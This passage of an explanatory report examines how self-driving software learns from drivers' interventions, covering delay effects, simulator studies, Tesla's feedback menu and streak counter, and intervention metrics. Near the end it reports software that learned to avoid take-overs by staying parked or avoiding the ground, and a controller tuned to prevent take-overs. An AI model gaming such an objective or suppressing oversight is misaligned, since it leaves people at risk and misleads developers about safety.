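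Part of LfDI's lead on the highway came from extra data, since it also learned from runs that nobody supervised, with every failure labelled as a 4. Without those runs it failed 50% of the time, still far below 85%. The comparison with Expert Intervention Learning depends on how the researchers adapted that method. They tried short and long windows of bad driving, found both worked poorly, and settled on counting a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a take-over.

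LfDI depends heavily on the supervisors' labels. In one test, when Zhu and colleagues replaced each supervisor's own label with the level of delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for, LfDI's failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Ordinary drivers have less reason to answer carefully, so their labels might be at least as poor as these.

Some delays arose naturally, but the researchers staged others by raising the target threshold as the software improved. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and supervising a small car on a flat, two-dimensional road is very different from sitting in a real car.

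### How much does the delay itself cost?

The highway results compare learning methods, not prompt and late supervisors. To test the effect of delay directly, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of interventions. It scored 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. LfDI, a more elaborate method, scored 3,863 on the high-delay data. That recovered a little over 60% of the loss but was still below HG-DAgger's score with low delay.

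This experiment used a simulated humanoid robot, which is too difficult for a person to control, so the supervisor was a program. It intervened when the robot's actions had differed too much from those the program would have taken. The result is good evidence that delay can harm learning, but it does not measure the effect in driving.

Delay does much less harm to some learning methods than to others. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested two methods whose only feedback is that a supervisor pressed an emergency stop. One trains the software only to avoid such stops, and its success rate fell from 62% with no delay to 1% with a delay of 32 steps. The other, RIFT, also penalises the software for departing from the policy it started with. It succeeded about 99% of the time at every delay tested, up to 64 steps.

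RIFT starts from a policy that already contains useful information about the task, so it depends less on working out which moment caused each stop. When Pronovost and colleagues instead gave it a starting policy that had learned only to avoid stops, its success rate stayed near 50%. The supervisors were again programs, and training took 2.5 million steps, or about 69 hours of driving at ten steps a second. A developer with a capable driving model might benefit from the same idea, but nobody has shown that it works when human drivers intervene late.

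### What ordinary drivers' corrections teach

Customers intervene for many reasons other than danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a test of whether a car can learn from these interventions without asking the driver anything. The 43 participants drove a 4.5 km rural route in a moving simulator. They steered while a Level 1 system controlled the speed, slowing for bends and speed limits.

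After two practice drives, each person made three drives with the ordinary system and then three with a version that learned. They could intervene on the first two drives of each set, but not on the third. The learning version started with the corrections from the second ordinary drive and updated its speeds after each later drive.

Drivers were assumed to press the pedals late and overreact, so the system extended each correction backwards by half its length, up to 3 seconds of driving. If a driver accelerated between the 400-metre and 460-metre points, the change would begin at 370 metres on the next drive. The system then averaged the driver's speed with its own and smoothed the result. If it had planned 60 km/h and the driver chose 80, it would plan 70 next time, and 75 after another correction to 80.

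| Measure | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the learned speeds. But everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers recruited participants internally, and all of them regularly used driver assistance. The fall in set-speed interventions is also partly due to how interventions were counted. The ordinary system didn't save drivers' changes, so they had to make them again on every drive. The learning system saved each change and applied it on later drives, which didn't count as an intervention. The fall in pedal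 interventions is better evidence that the speeds suited people.

The study does not show whether compensating for late reactions helped, because it did not include a learning system without that step. It was also too short to show whether drivers would eventually stop intervening.

### Safety, comfort, preference or mistake?

An intervention can call for very different lessons depending on its cause:

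| Reason | Example | What the software should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Driver brakes for a stopped car that the software missed | Avoid the driving that led to the danger |
| Comfort | Driver slows before a bend that the car was taking safely but roughly | Drive more smoothly |
| Preference | Driver wants to go slightly faster on a familiar road | Perhaps a personal setting for that road |
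| Mistake | Driver's knee knocks the steering wheel | Nothing |

A learning method that suits one of these reasons can be dangerous for another. Averaging is sensible for a preference. But if the car planned to cross a junction at 50 km/h and the driver stopped for a pedestrian, the average would be 25 km/h, which is wrong whether or not someone is crossing. The simulator study avoided this problem because no situation on its route required the driver to take over.

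Learning a driver's preferences can also lead the car to break the law. The ordinary system in the study never exceeded the speed limit, but the learning version could if the driver had done so. The driver might like this, but a developer would not want to extend the behavior to every car.

The learning system in the study also copied accidental interventions, and drivers found the results irritating and hard to undo. They may have been hard to undo because the system averaged each correction with the existing plan. If an accidental press raised the planned speed from 60 km/h to 70, correcting it to 60 each time would lower the plan to 65 on the next drive and 62.5 on the one after.

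One proposal is for software to classify each intervention first, then learn only from corrections that a driver repeats at the same place. This would filter out most slips and passing moods. But a correction that prevents a crash may happen only once, so the software needs a separate way to add safety interventions to the training data.

### What should the car ask?

Tesla's attempt to ask drivers why they intervened shows how easily the answers can become useless, although asking seems simpler than guessing. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026) reports that Tesla made its menu of reasons compulsory in late April 2026. Some drivers tapped an option at random to clear the screen. Others pressed the microphone button twice, which sent an empty recording.

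Tesla removed the menu in November with version 15 of the software. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many annoyed owners had been choosing "Critical" for every intervention. A system trained on those answers could treat an intervention made to choose a different parking space as a near-crash. Tesla has not explained the removal, so it may have had other reasons.

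The question could have appeared after the driver parked, with a short video as a reminder of what happened, instead of while the driver was resuming control. Zhu and colleagues point out that supervisors can label their interventions after all the driving is over.

Three answers would be particularly useful:

- The reason, with options for "by mistake" and "nothing was wrong".
- The driver's confidence that the car would have got into trouble, so that training can give doubtful cases less weight.
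- The moment when the trouble began, which the driver could mark on the video.

Marking the moment would measure the intervention delay more directly than a four-step severity scale. It would still be a judgement in hindsight, and the video might make a hazard look more obvious than it was. Customers should be able to skip the questions, since a missing answer does less damage than a false one. Test drivers are paid to supervise, so a company can expect more detail from them.

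The car can record some evidence without distracting the driver. If the driver monitoring camera shows that the driver looked up only half a second before taking over, the intervention was probably late. If the driver had been watching for 10 seconds, the delay may reflect a decision to let the software try. These recordings can't prove what the driver was thinking, but combined with the steering data, they could help a developer choose which few interventions to ask the driver about.

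Communication from the car to the driver matters too. The most common complaint in the 43-person study was that the car did not explain what it had learned. Some people gave the ordinary system a higher overall rating for that reason, even though they preferred the learned speeds. A message such as "slower here because of your last drive" would also give the driver a chance to reject a mistaken lesson.

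### When nobody intervenes

A menu can't record a reason for an intervention that never happened. *MILE* (2025) partly addresses this gap by modelling why a supervisor chooses not to intervene. This is difficult because a supervisor who does not intervene could be approving of the vehicle's behaviour, waiting before acting, distracted or asleep.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. A crash draws attention to the recording, but if a sleeping driver's car narrowly misses an obstacle, the data may look like a success.

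Experiments that drop interventions at random may understate the harm of human lapses, which come in long stretches. In Pronovost and colleagues' simulation, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time when the supervisor randomly missed 90% of the moments at which it should have intervened. But such a supervisor has an 88% chance of catching a mistake that lasts 20 steps (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a driver looking at a phone may miss all 20. Human lapses may also be most common on easy roads, where people expect no trouble.

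Zhu and colleagues' concern about trust suggests a loop in which better software gradually spoils its own training data:

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Corrections improve the software | Shown in simulators and small tests on vehicles |
| Better software increases trust | Plausible, but Zhu and colleagues assume it |
| Greater trust makes interventions rarer and later | Partly shown, since people miss more failures of consistently reliable automation |
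| Late interventions teach the software less | Shown with a simulated humanoid and an artificial supervisor |
| The remaining mistakes escape drivers and training | Not tested |

None of these studies follows the same people and software around the whole loop. The loop may also limit itself if a frightening mistake makes drivers more watchful, although drivers in Chen and Liu's experiment lost trust without responding faster. If interventions become rarer only because the software makes fewer mistakes, the loss of training data is acceptable.

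### Why fewer interventions can be a bad sign

The number of interventions depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how often the driver catches them. Suppose one version makes 10 serious mistakes in 10,000 miles and drivers catch 90% of them. The next version makes 5, but drivers have relaxed and catch only 60%.

| Version | Serious mistakes | Interventions | Mistakes nobody caught |
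|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| New | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In a hypothetical case, interventions fall by two-thirds and the software improves, but twice as many mistakes go uncorrected. A developer who counted only interventions could not rule this out.

An interface can make the count even less reliable by rewarding drivers for not intervening. In May 2026, Tesla added a live display of the distance since the last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* (2026). One owner later reached 25,000 miles. In a video he posted, the car drove over a huge pothole and then past a no-entry sign, according to InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak*. Braking or steering would have ended his streak. Other owners have found ways to take control without ending a streak,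 such as unfastening the seat belt or pressing the "park" button, reportedly even at motorway speeds. These methods are dangerous, and they may hide take-overs from anyone who counts only ordinary ones.

Software can reduce interventions without driving better. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simulated car received the same penalty for every human take-over and learned to stay parked. In Pronovost and colleagues' moon-landing simulation, a craft that had to avoid interventions near the ground learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing.

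Developers can also tune a car to keep its driver calm. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) models voluntary take-overs as the result of distrust that builds up over time, and trains a controller to prevent them. In one simulated example, the driver took over after 24 seconds with one conventional controller and after 47 seconds with another, but did not take over with the trained controller, which also drove more smoothly. The smoother ride may be more comfortable, but it could also reassure a driver whose car is about to miss a hazard.

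Crash statistics can also miss the software's role when a driver takes over too late. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within the last 5 seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If the software creates a danger and the driver takes over 10 seconds before the crash, the case would count under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. In Wang and Zhou's road data, an estimated quarter of conflicts lasted longer than 5 seconds after the system switched off.

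A more informative measure would include mistakes that drivers did not correct. Developers could review a random sample of driving without interventions, count the serious mistakes, and estimate what share of all serious mistakes drivers correct. The review would also show how often a system can safely learn from driving in which no one intervened.
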